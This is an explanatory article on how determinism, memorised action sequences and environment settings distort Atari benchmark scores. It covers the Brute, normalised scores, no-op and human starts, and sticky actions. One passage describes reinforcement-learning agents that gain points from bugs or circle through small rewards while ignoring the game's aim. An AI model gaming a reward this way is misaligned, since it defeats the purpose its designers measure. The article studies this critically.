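# How Environment Bugs and Determinism Distort Capability Comparisons on Game Benchmarks

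## How a game becomes a benchmark score

A game benchmark is a fixed set of games on which researchers test AI agents and compare their scores. Games suit this purpose because they have built-in scoring, so nobody has to judge the play by hand. Games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, have been the best-known set since 2013, and later benchmarks use StarCraft, Pokémon or puzzles written for the test. The results usually appear in a table with one row per agent, and most readers assume the highest-scoring agent is the most capable. That assumption fails when the score reflects a quirk of the game software or the test, and such quirks are common.

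### Inside one game of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The player scores points by breaking bricks and has five lives. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Atari software that researchers use, lists four actions that matter in this game: do nothing, fire, right and left.

An *agent* is the program that plays the game. It receives an observation (for Atari, usually the picture on the screen), picks an action, and then receives a new observation and a *reward*, which in Atari is the change in the game score. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with. An *episode* is one playthrough, from the reset to the loss of the last life, and the agent's score is the sum of its rewards over the episode. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action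 based on what it has received so far. Most Atari agents are trained with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to reward more likely.

Agents play these games on an *emulator*, a program that reproduces an old console so that its original games run on a modern computer. Most of this research emulates the 1977 Atari console with Stella, which produces 60 frames a second, as the original machine did. Neighbouring frames barely differ, so most agents do not choose a new action on every one. With a *frame skip* of 4, the emulator holds each action for four frames before the agent chooses again, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. Researchers do this mainly to save computing time, because running the emulator forward takes much less computation than having a neural network pick a move. Frame skipping also changes the game slightly, because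 the agent cannot move the paddle for just a single frame.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, February 2015) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The researchers trained it on about 38 days' worth of play for each game, then tested it over 30 episodes of at most five minutes each. This time limit is called the *episode cap*.

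In image recognition, researchers test a classifier on photographs it did not see in training. But when they train an agent on Breakout, they also test it on Breakout, with the same wall and ball. Unless they add some variation, the agent does not have to handle any situation it has not already met.

Scores also depend on chance. A network starts from random settings, and the agent tries random moves while it learns. The computer generates all of these chance events from a number called the *random seed*. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different scores, so one good run proves little. When van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) compared an improved DQN with the original in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, they trained with six seeds and plotted the median. Not every team has the computing power for that. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really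 Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) needed roughly a week on one graphics processor to train one agent on one game. They ran one seed on the full set of 61 games and five seeds on only 14 of them.

### Why games made by outsiders looked fair

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is the software that turned Atari games into a benchmark. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) presented it as a way to evaluate general, domain-independent AI. ALE takes one of 18 joystick-and-button actions from the agent, passes it to the emulator, Stella, and returns the screen and the reward. The agent is supposed to do well in as many games as possible without information specific to any of them.

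The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) uses Atari games to test general competence. A program that plays only chess may owe everything to what its makers know about chess, and a researcher who builds a new test may build one that happens to suit their own method. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) gave three reasons why Atari games avoid these problems. The games vary enough to demand general competence, people find them interesting and hard, and an independent party made them, which prevents experimenter's bias. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) still recommends the ALE partly for the third reason, since professional designers made its games for human enjoyment, although he grants that many researchers now consider the benchmark saturated.

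This argument overlooks a drawback of independence. Atari's designers made games for people playing at home with a joystick, so they had no reason to consider what a player could do with millions of attempts at an identical game, or to look for bugs that only a perfectly timed sequence of moves would trigger.

DQN is "general" in the sense that it learned 49 games with one algorithm and the same settings. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each game, so the network that plays Breakout cannot play Pong. The 49 scores therefore measure the learning method, and "a better agent" in the Atari literature nearly always means a better learning method.

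Bellemare and colleagues divided the games into training games and test games so that researchers would not tune their methods on the games used for evaluation. Researchers would adjust a method's settings on five training games, freeze the settings, and only then run the method on the rest. The method would still learn each test game from scratch with those settings. According to Castro, this practice has become less common, and papers now tend to tune and report on the same set of games.

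### From points to percentages

Raw scores do not add up across games. A point in Breakout is a real achievement, while in Seaquest a competent human collects tens of thousands. To put the games on one scale, researchers convert each raw score into a *human-normalised score*:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Here "agent" is the agent's average score, "random" is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random, and "human" is the score of some chosen person. Random play becomes 0% and the chosen person's score becomes 100%. Subtracting the random score matters most in games where useless play still changes the score. In Pong, where scores can be negative, random play averages −20.7.

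Suppose random play in an imaginary game earns 20 points, a human earns 220, and an agent earns 170. The agent's human-normalised score is (170 − 20) / (220 − 20) = 150 / 200, or 75%. Mnih and colleagues set their threshold for "human-level" at 75%, so this agent would qualify. If the human baseline came from a stronger player who earns 620, the same agent playing the same way would score 150 / 600, or 25%.

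The same raw score can be above or far below human level, depending on the reference scores used to normalize it. For the game Asterix, Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2013 that random play scored 288 points, a beginner 620, and BASS, an early learning agent, 860. This gives BASS a normalized score of 172%, well above human level. Most papers now use reference scores from 2015, which are 210 for random play and 8,503.3 for the human. With these, 860 points is about 8%. The second percentage is rough because the 2013 and 2015 tests also differed in other ways, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

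The usual 100% mark comes from one professional games tester, whom Mnih and colleagues employed for the DQN paper. The tester practised each game for around two hours, then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes, with the sound off and no saving or pausing. This is a reasonable yardstick, based on roughly an afternoon of one person's play per game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) and *ANO* (2026) still take their human and random scores from Mnih and colleagues. For three games, *ANO* takes its reference scores from elsewhere, and the human scores there are 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000, which are so round that they look more like estimates than averages of actual play.

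Since the denominator differs from game to game, a small disagreement about the human's score can become a large one about the agent's. *Improving Weak World Models* lists Breakout at 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, a gap of 28.8 points, so each extra point adds about 3.5 percentage points to the normalized score. Van Hasselt and colleagues used 1.6 and 27.9 for the same game and reported a DQN score of 303.9, which is 1,149% with their pair and 1,049% with the other. The different human scores therefore shift the result by about 100 percentage points, the whole distance from random play to the human.

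The score that counts as 0% also depends on a choice, which is how often the random player acts. Mnih and colleagues had theirs press a new button ten times a second, about as fast as a person can fire. When they raised the rate to 60 times a second, DQN's percentage changed by more than 5% in six of the 49 games, including Breakout.

If two agents share both references, the formula still ranks them on any single game exactly as their raw scores do. Problems arise when the percentages are used to call an agent "superhuman", or when they are averaged over many games, where a denominator as small as Breakout's can let one game dominate the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) addresses part of the problem by attaching the label "Expert" to percentages computed against professional testers, which tells the reader whose performance counts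 as 100%. Toromanoff and colleagues went further and proposed world records as the reference.

### Playing with and without looking

Two agents can earn the same score in Breakout in different ways. One watches the ball, works out where it will come down, and moves the paddle there. Its policy is *closed-loop*, meaning that each action depends on what the agent currently observes. The other follows a fixed sequence of actions, such as fire, move right for twelve frames, stay still for thirty, and move left for eight, until the game ends. This policy is *open-loop* because the actions are chosen without observing the game.

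The list of moves can work perfectly on an Atari emulator, though it would fail within seconds against a human opponent or with a real ball on a real table. The original console had no source of randomness, and in almost every game the Stella emulator produces the same result from the same starting state and actions. Such an environment is *deterministic*. If every episode starts from the same state, a list that clears the wall once will clear it every time. If the ball launches a few frames late, the same moves send the paddle to where the ball would have been without the delay.

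The score alone does not distinguish these two agents, and the distinction is not always sharp. A network that takes every frame as input is closed-loop in form, but if every episode contains the same screens in the same order, it only needs to respond well to those screens and may respond poorly to any others.

### From a higher score to a more capable agent

Researchers use the table to infer that if agent A scored higher than agent B, A is more capable. This inference is useful only if "capable" means something beyond the table. Castro points out that most of the field hopes its methods will carry over to real problems and has no interest in building superhuman video game players. Machado and colleagues, who relied on game scores themselves, warned that a score "in and of itself, is not necessarily an indicator of AI progress". The inference can fail in three ways.

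In a deterministic game, an agent can memorise a sequence of actions that works and learn little about playing. Its score is correct and repeatable under the same conditions, but does not predict how it will perform when anything changes. The ALE's maintainers treat the search for one good sequence and the search for a policy that withstands disturbance as separate lines of research. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the software now randomly repeats some of the agent's previous actions by default (*sticky actions*) to help separate the two.

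**The agent gains points from a bug.** An *exploit* is a way of gaining score from a bug or an unintended rule of the environment. For example, if a faulty version of Breakout awarded points for a brick again whenever the ball crosses the place where it used to be, an agent that discovered this could accumulate points without ever clearing the wall. Surprising play is not always an exploit. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through the side of Breakout's wall and send the ball up behind it, where it knocks out bricks on its own. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) rightly presents this as a far-sighted strategy, since the game rewards it by design and human players do it too. Other cases are less clear. Machado and colleagues describe agents that circle through a loop of small rewards and ignore what a person would regard as the aim of the game, which may not involve a programming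 error. Bugs can also take points away, so the better agent may get the lower score.

**The agents played under different conditions.** Even if both agents learned to play as intended, this makes the comparison unsound. The conditions for training, testing and scoring are called the *evaluation protocol*, and they include more settings than a results table can hold. One setting is whether an episode of Breakout ends when the agent loses one life or all five. Castro found that this choice can change DQN's results considerably, and that popular software libraries have different defaults. Dopamine and Gymnasium continue the episode after a lost life, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it. Two researchers who run the same algorithm with default settings can therefore be testing it under different rules without knowing it. The choice of games also matters. When Castro compared DQN with Rainbow,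 a later and usually stronger agent, on various subsets of the Atari games, the ranking changed with the subset. For language models, the protocol also includes the *harness*, the code that gives the model observations, keeps its history and passes its actions to the game.

Re-running every competing agent under one protocol would fix most of this last problem, but researchers often skip it because it takes so much computation. For Toromanoff and colleagues, running one agent takes a week per game, or more than a year of processor time for the full Atari set. Copying a competing agent's score from an earlier paper takes no computation, but that score still reflects the conditions under which it was measured.

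## The Brute: high Atari scores from memorised moves

In 2015, Bellemare and colleagues, who had created the ALE, briefly described the Brute, an algorithm that uses trial and error to build a fixed list of moves for an Atari game. It works only because the same moves always lead to the same result on the emulator, which was not true when people played the game on a console at home.

### Why play at home varied

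In the Atari game Adventure, a bat steals items and hides them at random around the game world. In River Raid, the enemies move unpredictably. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how programmers created this variation on a console that had no source of randomness. They commonly used a short routine that generates a random-looking sequence, computing each number from the one before. The sequence always began from the same number, because the programmer had to write that number into the cartridge. To get around this, the game drew a new number on every frame, including while the title screen was showing. At 60 frames a second, a person who started playing after 3 seconds was 180 steps into the sequence and a person who started after 3.1 seconds was 186 steps in, so they faced different games. Other games used the player's actions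 as the source of variation.

A program can start on the same frame every time. If it also makes the same moves, the game's random-number routine produces the same numbers, and the bat steals the same items. Resetting an Atari game can also leave different values in the machine's timers and memory, but Machado and colleagues note that the ALE contains code to prevent this and guarantee a single starting configuration. The exact repetition is therefore partly a product of the research software.

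### How the Brute builds its list

The Brute stores its experience as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node stands for the complete history of actions and observations up to that point. Each episode is one path from the root to a leaf, where the game ends.

In a game with real randomness, an agent would have to try an action many times to learn what it usually leads to. The Brute needs only one try for each history and action, because the result will be the same every time. After each episode it works backwards from the leaf to the root and updates the value of every action it took. Leaving out the discount that Machado and colleagues apply to later rewards, the rule is:

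$$\hat{q}(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat{q}(h',b)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, $r$ is the number of points it earned, $h'$ is the longer history that results, and $b$ stands for each possible next action. If the action ends the game, its value is $r$. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so they don't affect the maximum. The value $\hat{q}(h,a)$ is the most points the agent has collected from that action to the end of the game. It is a lower bound on the most the agent could collect, since some untried sequence may do better.

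In the next episode the Brute takes the highest-valued action at each node, so it replays the best path it has found. It sometimes takes a random action instead, to look for something better, with a probability of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of one more than the number of earlier visits to the node. This probability is about 7% after one visit and 1% after a hundred, so the agent experiments less on the early part of its path, which it has visited most often. At a node it has never visited, it acts at random.

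Suppose an imaginary game lasts three moves, each of them left (L) or right (R). The Brute's first three episodes might go like this:

| Episode | Moves | Points for each move | Total | Value of L at the start | Value of R at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, L, R | 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | untried |
| 2 | R, R, L | 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | L, L, L | 0, 10, 20 | 30 | 30 | 5 |

The first episode is random. In the second, a random deviation at the first move leads the agent to new states, where it earns less. In the third, it follows its best path, L then L, and deviates at the last move by playing L again. That move earns 20 points, where R had earned none, so the value of the second L rises to 10 + 20 = 30 and the value of the first L rises to 0 + 30 = 30. From then on, the agent plays L, L, L unless it randomly deviates. If R, R, R were worth 100 points, the Brute would need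 two random deviations in the same episode to discover that reward.

A real game is far too large to search this way in full. In Machado and colleagues' tests, an episode could last five minutes, or 3,600 decisions, with 18 possible actions at each. The number of possible sequences has more than 4,500 digits, and the Brute made only 10 million decisions in total. Machado and colleagues think it succeeded because, in most of the games, a single action matters little compared with the larger goal it serves. An agent can therefore do well by sticking to one promising sequence of actions and occasionally varying it.

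The Brute ignores what is on the screen and does not identify objects such as a ball or an enemy. Observations are formally part of each history, but in a deterministic game the actions alone determine them. If two different paths lead to the same screen, the Brute stores them as separate nodes and carries nothing over from one to the other. It needs only the points, a signal that the game has ended, and an identical restart. The algorithm is simple enough to serve as a beginner's example in Stable Retro, a toolkit for training agents on classic video games. The Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* guide to the toolkit says that "it doesn't look at the screen at all" and describes it as effective.

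### What it scored

Machado and colleagues report that in the 2015 tests the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. They then ran their own comparison of the Brute with two learning methods, DQN and Sarsa(λ), on the five games that the ALE's creators had set aside for tuning. Sarsa(λ), the older method, scored each action by a weighted sum of hand-designed features called Blob-PROST, which describe patches of colour on the screen and their relative positions. Each agent trained for 50 million frames without added randomness, and its score is the average over its last 100 training episodes.

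| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |

The Brute scored roughly twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. The researchers ran the Brute 24 times and DQN five times, and the gaps are much larger than the typical spread between runs, so luck in a few runs does not explain them. In Asterix, the Brute's human-normalised score is roughly 81% and DQN's is roughly 40%, using the usual reference scores. An agent that ignores the screen would therefore have passed the 75% threshold for "human-level".

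The Brute did badly in the other three games. Its drop from 45 wins in 55 games to two in five does not show that learning methods had caught up, since the 2015 tests used a different evaluation protocol and five games are a small sample. In the later table, DQN was trained for only 50 million frames, a quarter of the usual amount, so the Brute's wins were over an undertrained agent.

The Brute's most instructive failure is Freeway, where it scored 1.1. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. An agent can do this without watching the cars. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) analysed a trained network for Freeway and found that it pressed Up at every step. The Brute probably failed to find this policy because of how it explores. Of the 18 actions, six push the joystick up and six push it down, so a chicken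 under random control wanders back and forth and rarely reaches the far side. Until it does, the Brute has no points to pass back up the tree. The low score reflects a weak search, and a better search for fixed sequences could have done much better.

### One decision every three seconds

Machado and colleagues also cite *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) as evidence that memorising agents could reach top scores. Braylan and colleagues evolved small neural networks on six games and varied how long the agent held each action. In Space Invaders, their best networks held each action for 60 frames, or one second, and averaged 1,912 points. The early DQN of 2013, which chose a new action every few frames, scored 581. In Seaquest, the best networks held each action for 180 frames, or three seconds, and reached 2,258 points,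 compared with DQN's 1,705.

An agent that commits to an action for three seconds cannot dodge anything that appears during that time. If it survives anyway, a natural explanation is that the same things appear at the same moments in every episode, so evolution can select networks whose moves happen to avoid them. The scoring method also favours such networks, because Braylan and colleagues counted the best single episode that any network had achieved so far, and in a deterministic game a lucky episode can be repeated.

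This is weaker evidence than the Brute provides. The networks received information about the objects on the screen at each decision, and Braylan and colleagues never discuss determinism or memorisation. They suggest other reasons for the high scores, including that longer actions lead to more varied exploration. Long actions also failed where precise timing matters. In Breakout, networks that held each action for 180 frames always scored zero. The experiment shows that networks can score highly in some Atari games even when they receive information about the screen very infrequently, which is consistent with memorisation but does not establish it.

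### Whether DQN was memorising too

The Brute's scores show that the deterministic ALE could not distinguish memorised moves from responsive play, but not that DQN had learned a list of moves.

Some later evidence seems to support the suspicion about learned agents in general. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on seven deterministic Atari games. Unlike DQN, these networks had a memory. The researchers converted each network into a finite-state machine, a diagram of internal states with arrows from each state to the next. Most states had only one successor, but at a few "decision points" the next state depended on what was on the screen. They then deleted all but one branch at every decision point, which left a policy that ignored the screen. No score fell in any of the seven games. One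 machine for Space Invaders lost 102 decision points and still scored 1,820, while Breakout stayed at 404 and Pong at 21.

In a deterministic game, a fixed list of moves can match any agent's score, however that agent plays, so the Brute's high scores are less damning than they look. For example, anyone can record the moves of an agent that tracks the ball perfectly, replay them from the same start, and get the same score.

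In Boxing, whether the network appears to use its observations depends on which of two equivalent machines is examined. The first had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it looked like a pure list of moves. When the researchers compressed it into an equivalent machine with 19 states, all 19 were decision points. Both score 100, but the larger machine can track its place in the game by counting steps, while the smaller one has to use the screen. The 2018 paper had examined only compressed machines, and concluded that the Boxing network does use its observations.

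The deletion test gives a different result when a task varies. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart from a slightly different starting position each time, the machines still had two decision points after the test. To learn whether an Atari agent responds to the screen, researchers likewise have to change something and see whether the agent copes. DQN faced a little variation in the five-game comparison because it took a random action at 1% of its decisions, or up to 36 times in a full episode. A network that had learned only one exact sequence of screens would probably have struggled after the first few random actions. When Machado and colleagues made the environment itself unreliable, DQN's scores hardly changed, while the Brute's fell sharply.

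### Is memorising a legitimate solution?

Hausknecht and Stone asked other researchers whether an agent can count as general if it memorises many deterministic games. There is a reasonable case that it can. The Brute is a single algorithm that uses no game-specific information, and it had the same number of frames as the algorithms it was compared with. If the task is to score as many points as possible in the ALE of the time, repeating successful moves is part of the task, and an agent that doesn't do so scores lower than it could. The Farama Foundation also recognises the search for successful sequences of moves in deterministic games as research in its own right.

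Machado and colleagues reply that the approach is unlikely to succeed outside the ALE, because in most problems of interest nobody can reproduce a sequence of situations and actions exactly. This argument is about usefulness, and it allows for exceptions where exact repetition is possible. Another objection is that a memorised sequence solves a version of the game that differs from the one people played. River Raid's programmers went out of their way to make its enemies unpredictable, and the enemies repeat themselves only because the ALE restarts from an identical state and the agent never delays.

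Which side is right depends on the claim the score is meant to support. The Brute's 6,909 points in Asterix are sound evidence that an algorithm can find good sequences of moves in a repeatable system. Most Atari papers, however, use scores to argue that a method learns to act well based on what is on the screen, and for that purpose the deterministic results table ranked the wrong agent first.

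## Random starts and sticky actions: the attempts to stop memorisation

A fixed list of moves works only if the game repeats exactly. Researchers have tried to prevent this repetition by changing the state in which the agent takes control at the start of an episode, and by interfering with its actions during play. Ideally, these changes would make a memorised list fail without affecting an agent that watches the screen, but no method does both perfectly.

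### Waiting before play begins

In a *no-op start*, the agent does nothing for a random number of frames at the beginning of the episode. Mnih and colleagues used up to 30 frames, or half a second of play, when they tested DQN. This brings back some of the variation that people had when they played at home.

No-op starts vary only the starting state. After the initial wait of 0 to 30 no-ops, the game is still deterministic, so a memorising agent needs at most 31 lists of moves, one for each possible start, and some way to tell which one applies. Machado and colleagues conclude that methods like the Brute still perform well under no-op starts, and note that the wait has no effect in some games, such as Freeway.

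### Taking over from a person

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a harder test called *human starts*. In each game, the agent took over from 100 different moments sampled from a professional player's recorded play, and its score included only the points it earned after taking over.

DQN did badly from human starts in some games. In Asterix it averaged 6,012 points with no-op starts but 125 with human starts, where random play averaged 165. Going by the raw scores that Nair and colleagues list, DQN did worse than random play in seven of the 49 games when it began from human starts, though it beat random play in all seven with no-op starts.

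DQN probably learned responses that suited the screens its own play produced but were useless on those a professional's play produced. It is less likely to have memorised a list of actions, since the occasional random actions in its tests would have disrupted one. In other games its skill carried over. It scored 304 points in Breakout from human starts, compared with 401 from no-op starts, and 16.2 in Pong, compared with 18.9. Some of that loss is unavoidable because, as Machado and colleagues point out, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong cannot reach the maximum score of 21.

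The choice of start also changes comparisons between agents. A version of DQN that Nair and colleagues built to train on many machines at once beat the original in 31 of 49 games with no-op starts and in 41 with human starts. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw a similar effect with Double DQN, their improved version of DQN. With no-op starts, the median human-normalised score over 49 games was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN. With human starts, the medians were 47.5% and 88.4%, so Double DQN's lead grew from 21 percentage points to 41. Van Hasselt and colleagues took this as a sign that Double DQN's solutions do not exploit determinism.

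The evidence of memorisation from changing the starting state is weaker than it looks, because the episode cap also rose from five minutes to 30 and the human reference scores changed. In Beam Rider, DQN's raw score rose from 6,846 to 8,672, but its normalised score fell from 120% to 57% because the human reference rose from 5,775 to 14,961.

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) provide a cleaner comparison in *Rainbow*, capping their own agents at 30 minutes under both kinds of start. They argue that the gap between the two scores shows how far an agent has overfitted to its own way of playing. The table gives median human-normalised scores over 57 games for DQN agents with one or more modifications.

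| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
| Prioritized Double DQN | 140% | 128% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Every agent does worse from human starts, but the losses are uneven. DQN loses only 11 points, which suggests that the starting states explain only part of its earlier fall. Prioritized Double DQN, which replays surprising experiences more often during training, moves from fourth place to second. Its three-point lead over Distributional DQN is too small to mean much, especially since Hessel and colleagues copied some scores from earlier papers. It also goes from 11 points behind Dueling Double DQN to 11 points ahead.

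Like no-op starts, human starts leave the rest of the episode deterministic. An agent that trained on the 100 starting points could memorise a separate sequence of actions for each, so the test works only if agents train from other starting points. Someone also has to choose the starting points, which reintroduces the experimenter's bias that Atari games were supposed to avoid.

### A memorising agent on 61 games

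In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone measured how well different kinds of randomness disrupt an agent known to memorise. They tested two agents from an earlier project on 61 games. Both agents were produced by NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. The memorising agent had evolved in fully deterministic games. The other had evolved while taking a random action 0.5% of the time, which made it a weaker player but more tolerant of disturbance. Hausknecht and Stone wanted a form of randomness that would lower the memorising agent's scores without hurting the other agent's.

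| What they added | Memorising agent | Noise-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 499 no-ops at the start | Score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was always zero | Large drop |
| Random actions during play | Large drop, even at 0.5% | Larger drop than with repeated actions |
| Random repeats of the last action | Drop as large as with random actions | Very little effect |

Repeating actions came out best, but the test was rather hard on no-op starts. The noise-trained agent had practised with random actions but never with delayed starts, and 499 no-ops keep it still for more than eight seconds, which can kill it in some games before it makes a decision. Mnih and colleagues used a much lower limit of 30. Hausknecht and Stone also evaluated each agent only once per setting, although averaging over 61 games partly compensates for this.

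### Random actions and random frame skips

Random actions disturb the whole episode, so a memorised list of actions soon stops working. They also penalise careful play. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. An agent on an edge cube can't prevent this if the environment may replace its next move with any other.

Hausknecht and Stone also raised a practical difficulty, which is whether the ALE should tell the agent when it has replaced an action. Doing so requires a more complicated interface, but otherwise the agent may lack information it needs to learn. They considered the least bad option to be agreeing on a standard rate of random actions and trusting researchers to apply and report it themselves.

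OpenAI's Gym, a library of test environments, instead varied the frame skip, so that each action lasted two, three or four frames, chosen at random. The game always carried out the action the agent chose. But the timing differences added up, so after 100 actions a memorised sequence of actions was typically about eight frames ahead of or behind the game.

Machado and colleagues objected that the method forces every agent to use frame skipping, and that an agent cannot respond to anything that happens while an action is running. New actions also take effect immediately, which gives the agent perfect reaction time. They also considered environments such as StarCraft, where unpredictable communication delays supply the randomness, but those delays depend on the hardware, so other researchers cannot reproduce them.

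### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues recommended *sticky actions*, which resemble Hausknecht and Stone's random repeats. At each frame, the environment ignores the agent's new action with a fixed probability and executes the previous action again. This probability is called the stickiness, $\varsigma$. If the agent asks for action $a_t$ at frame $t$, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

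where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed on the frame before. The recommended value is $\varsigma = 0.25$.

The sticky-action rule had three design aims. The executed action should depend only on the agent's current choice and the last action executed, so the environment does not need a long memory. Games should not become harder for agents that do not rely on determinism. The rule should also be easy to add to the ALE without changing the Stella emulator inside it.

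Suppose an agent in Breakout has been moving left and now asks to move right, and keeps asking. For the old action to run for exactly $k$ extra frames, the environment has to repeat it $k$ times, each with probability $\varsigma$, and then let the new action through, with probability $1-\varsigma$:

$$P(k \text{ extra frames}) = \varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$$

With a stickiness of 0.25, a new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 18.75% of the time and two frames late about 4.7% of the time. The average delay is $\varsigma/(1-\varsigma)$, or a third of a frame, which is less than 6 milliseconds. The preprint by Machado and colleagues gives the probability of a $k$-frame delay as $(1-\varsigma)^k\varsigma$, with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped. This must be a mistake, because it would mean that only a quarter of new actions took effect at once, which contradicts the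 preprint's own rule.

These small delays make exact repetition very unlikely. A list with 20 changes of action runs exactly as planned only if all 20 take effect at once, and the probability of that is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. A list can still succeed if its timing doesn't have to be exact, since a paddle that arrives one frame late may still hit the ball. But a late hit can send the ball somewhere else, and then the remaining actions no longer fit the state of the game.

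With a frame skip of 4, the environment applies the sticky-action rule separately to each of the four frames. Once the new action executes, it becomes the "previous action", so further repeats change nothing until the agent chooses something else. The probability that the old action repeats for all four frames is $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%. If a researcher's code applied the rule once per decision instead, 25% of the agent's changes of action would have no effect for a full four frames, and the average delay would be four times as long. A description of an experiment as using "25% stickiness" is therefore incomplete unless it also states whether the rule applies per frame or per decision.

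The agent can also plan around the delay. In Q\*bert, if it switches to doing nothing four frames before it lands on an edge cube, the chance that the old hop command is still in effect when it lands is about 0.4%. Under a random delay that the agent could not cancel, the old action would continue until the delay ran out, whatever the agent chose next.

### What happened to the scores

Machado and colleagues repeated their five-game comparison of the Brute, Sarsa(λ) and DQN with a stickiness of 0.25. The table lists each agent's score without stickiness, then with it. The random-play scores are the usual reference values listed by van Hasselt and colleagues.

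| Game | Random play | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's performance fell almost to the level of random play. The same moves soon produce a slightly different screen, so the Brute keeps reaching histories it has never seen, where it acts at random.

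DQN's scores barely changed with sticky actions. Its largest loss was 11%, in Asterix, which is within the normal spread between training runs. Sarsa(λ) lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, and with 24 runs per setting, those losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Either Sarsa(λ) was also relying on determinism to some extent, or sticky actions make the games a little harder for it. In Space Invaders, Sarsa(λ) scored higher than DQN without sticky actions but about 100 points lower with them.

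Sticky actions cannot expose every open-loop policy. Hausknecht and Stone observed that repeating the last action has no effect on a policy that always chooses the same action. The Freeway network that presses Up at every step is one example, so the high Freeway scores in the table are not evidence that the agents were responding to the cars.

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared DQN with a simplified Rainbow, with and without sticky actions, in *Dopamine*, their paper on the research software of that name. Sticky actions usually lowered scores, although Rainbow seemed to improve slightly in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN in both conditions. Rankings are less stable when agents' scores are closer. When they switched four agents from their published settings to Dopamine's defaults, the leader in Seaquest changed from C51 to IQN, both later variants of DQN. Several settings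 changed at once, so sticky actions may not have caused the reversal.

### Who uses it

The ALE had a version of this rule two years before Machado and colleagues recommended it. The Farama Foundation dates random action repeats, with a default probability of 0.25, to version 0.5.0, which appears in the ALE's *ChangeLog* by October 2015. Many researchers kept publishing deterministic results. Castro and colleagues list the published settings of DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, and none of the four used sticky actions.

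Gym and its successor Gymnasium offered each game in several versions, which made the choice easy to overlook:

| Version | Frames per action | Probability of repeating the last action |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 25% |
| v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0% |
| NoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0% |
| v5 | 4 | 25% |

A researcher who moved from v0 to v4, expecting an update, turned sticky actions off. The Farama Foundation's *Atari* page now recommends v5 because v5 follows Machado and colleagues' advice. The documentation has been inconsistent, since an older Gym page gives v5 a frame skip of 5.

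In version 0.11 of the ALE, the Farama Foundation cut the registered Atari environments from 960 to 210. It kept v5, which it recommends, and also kept NoFrameskip-v4 because it was "the most popular environment". NoFrameskip-v4 is deterministic unless the researcher adds randomness separately.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) trained its agents on v5 with a stickiness of 0.25. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) did the same and also used up to 30 no-ops. But its code added a frame skip of 4 on top of v5's built-in frame skip of 4, so each action lasted 16 frames and the agent made fewer than four decisions a second instead of 15. The paper discloses this, and all its agents share the setting, so they can be compared fairly with each other but not with agents from other papers, even though the stickiness matches.

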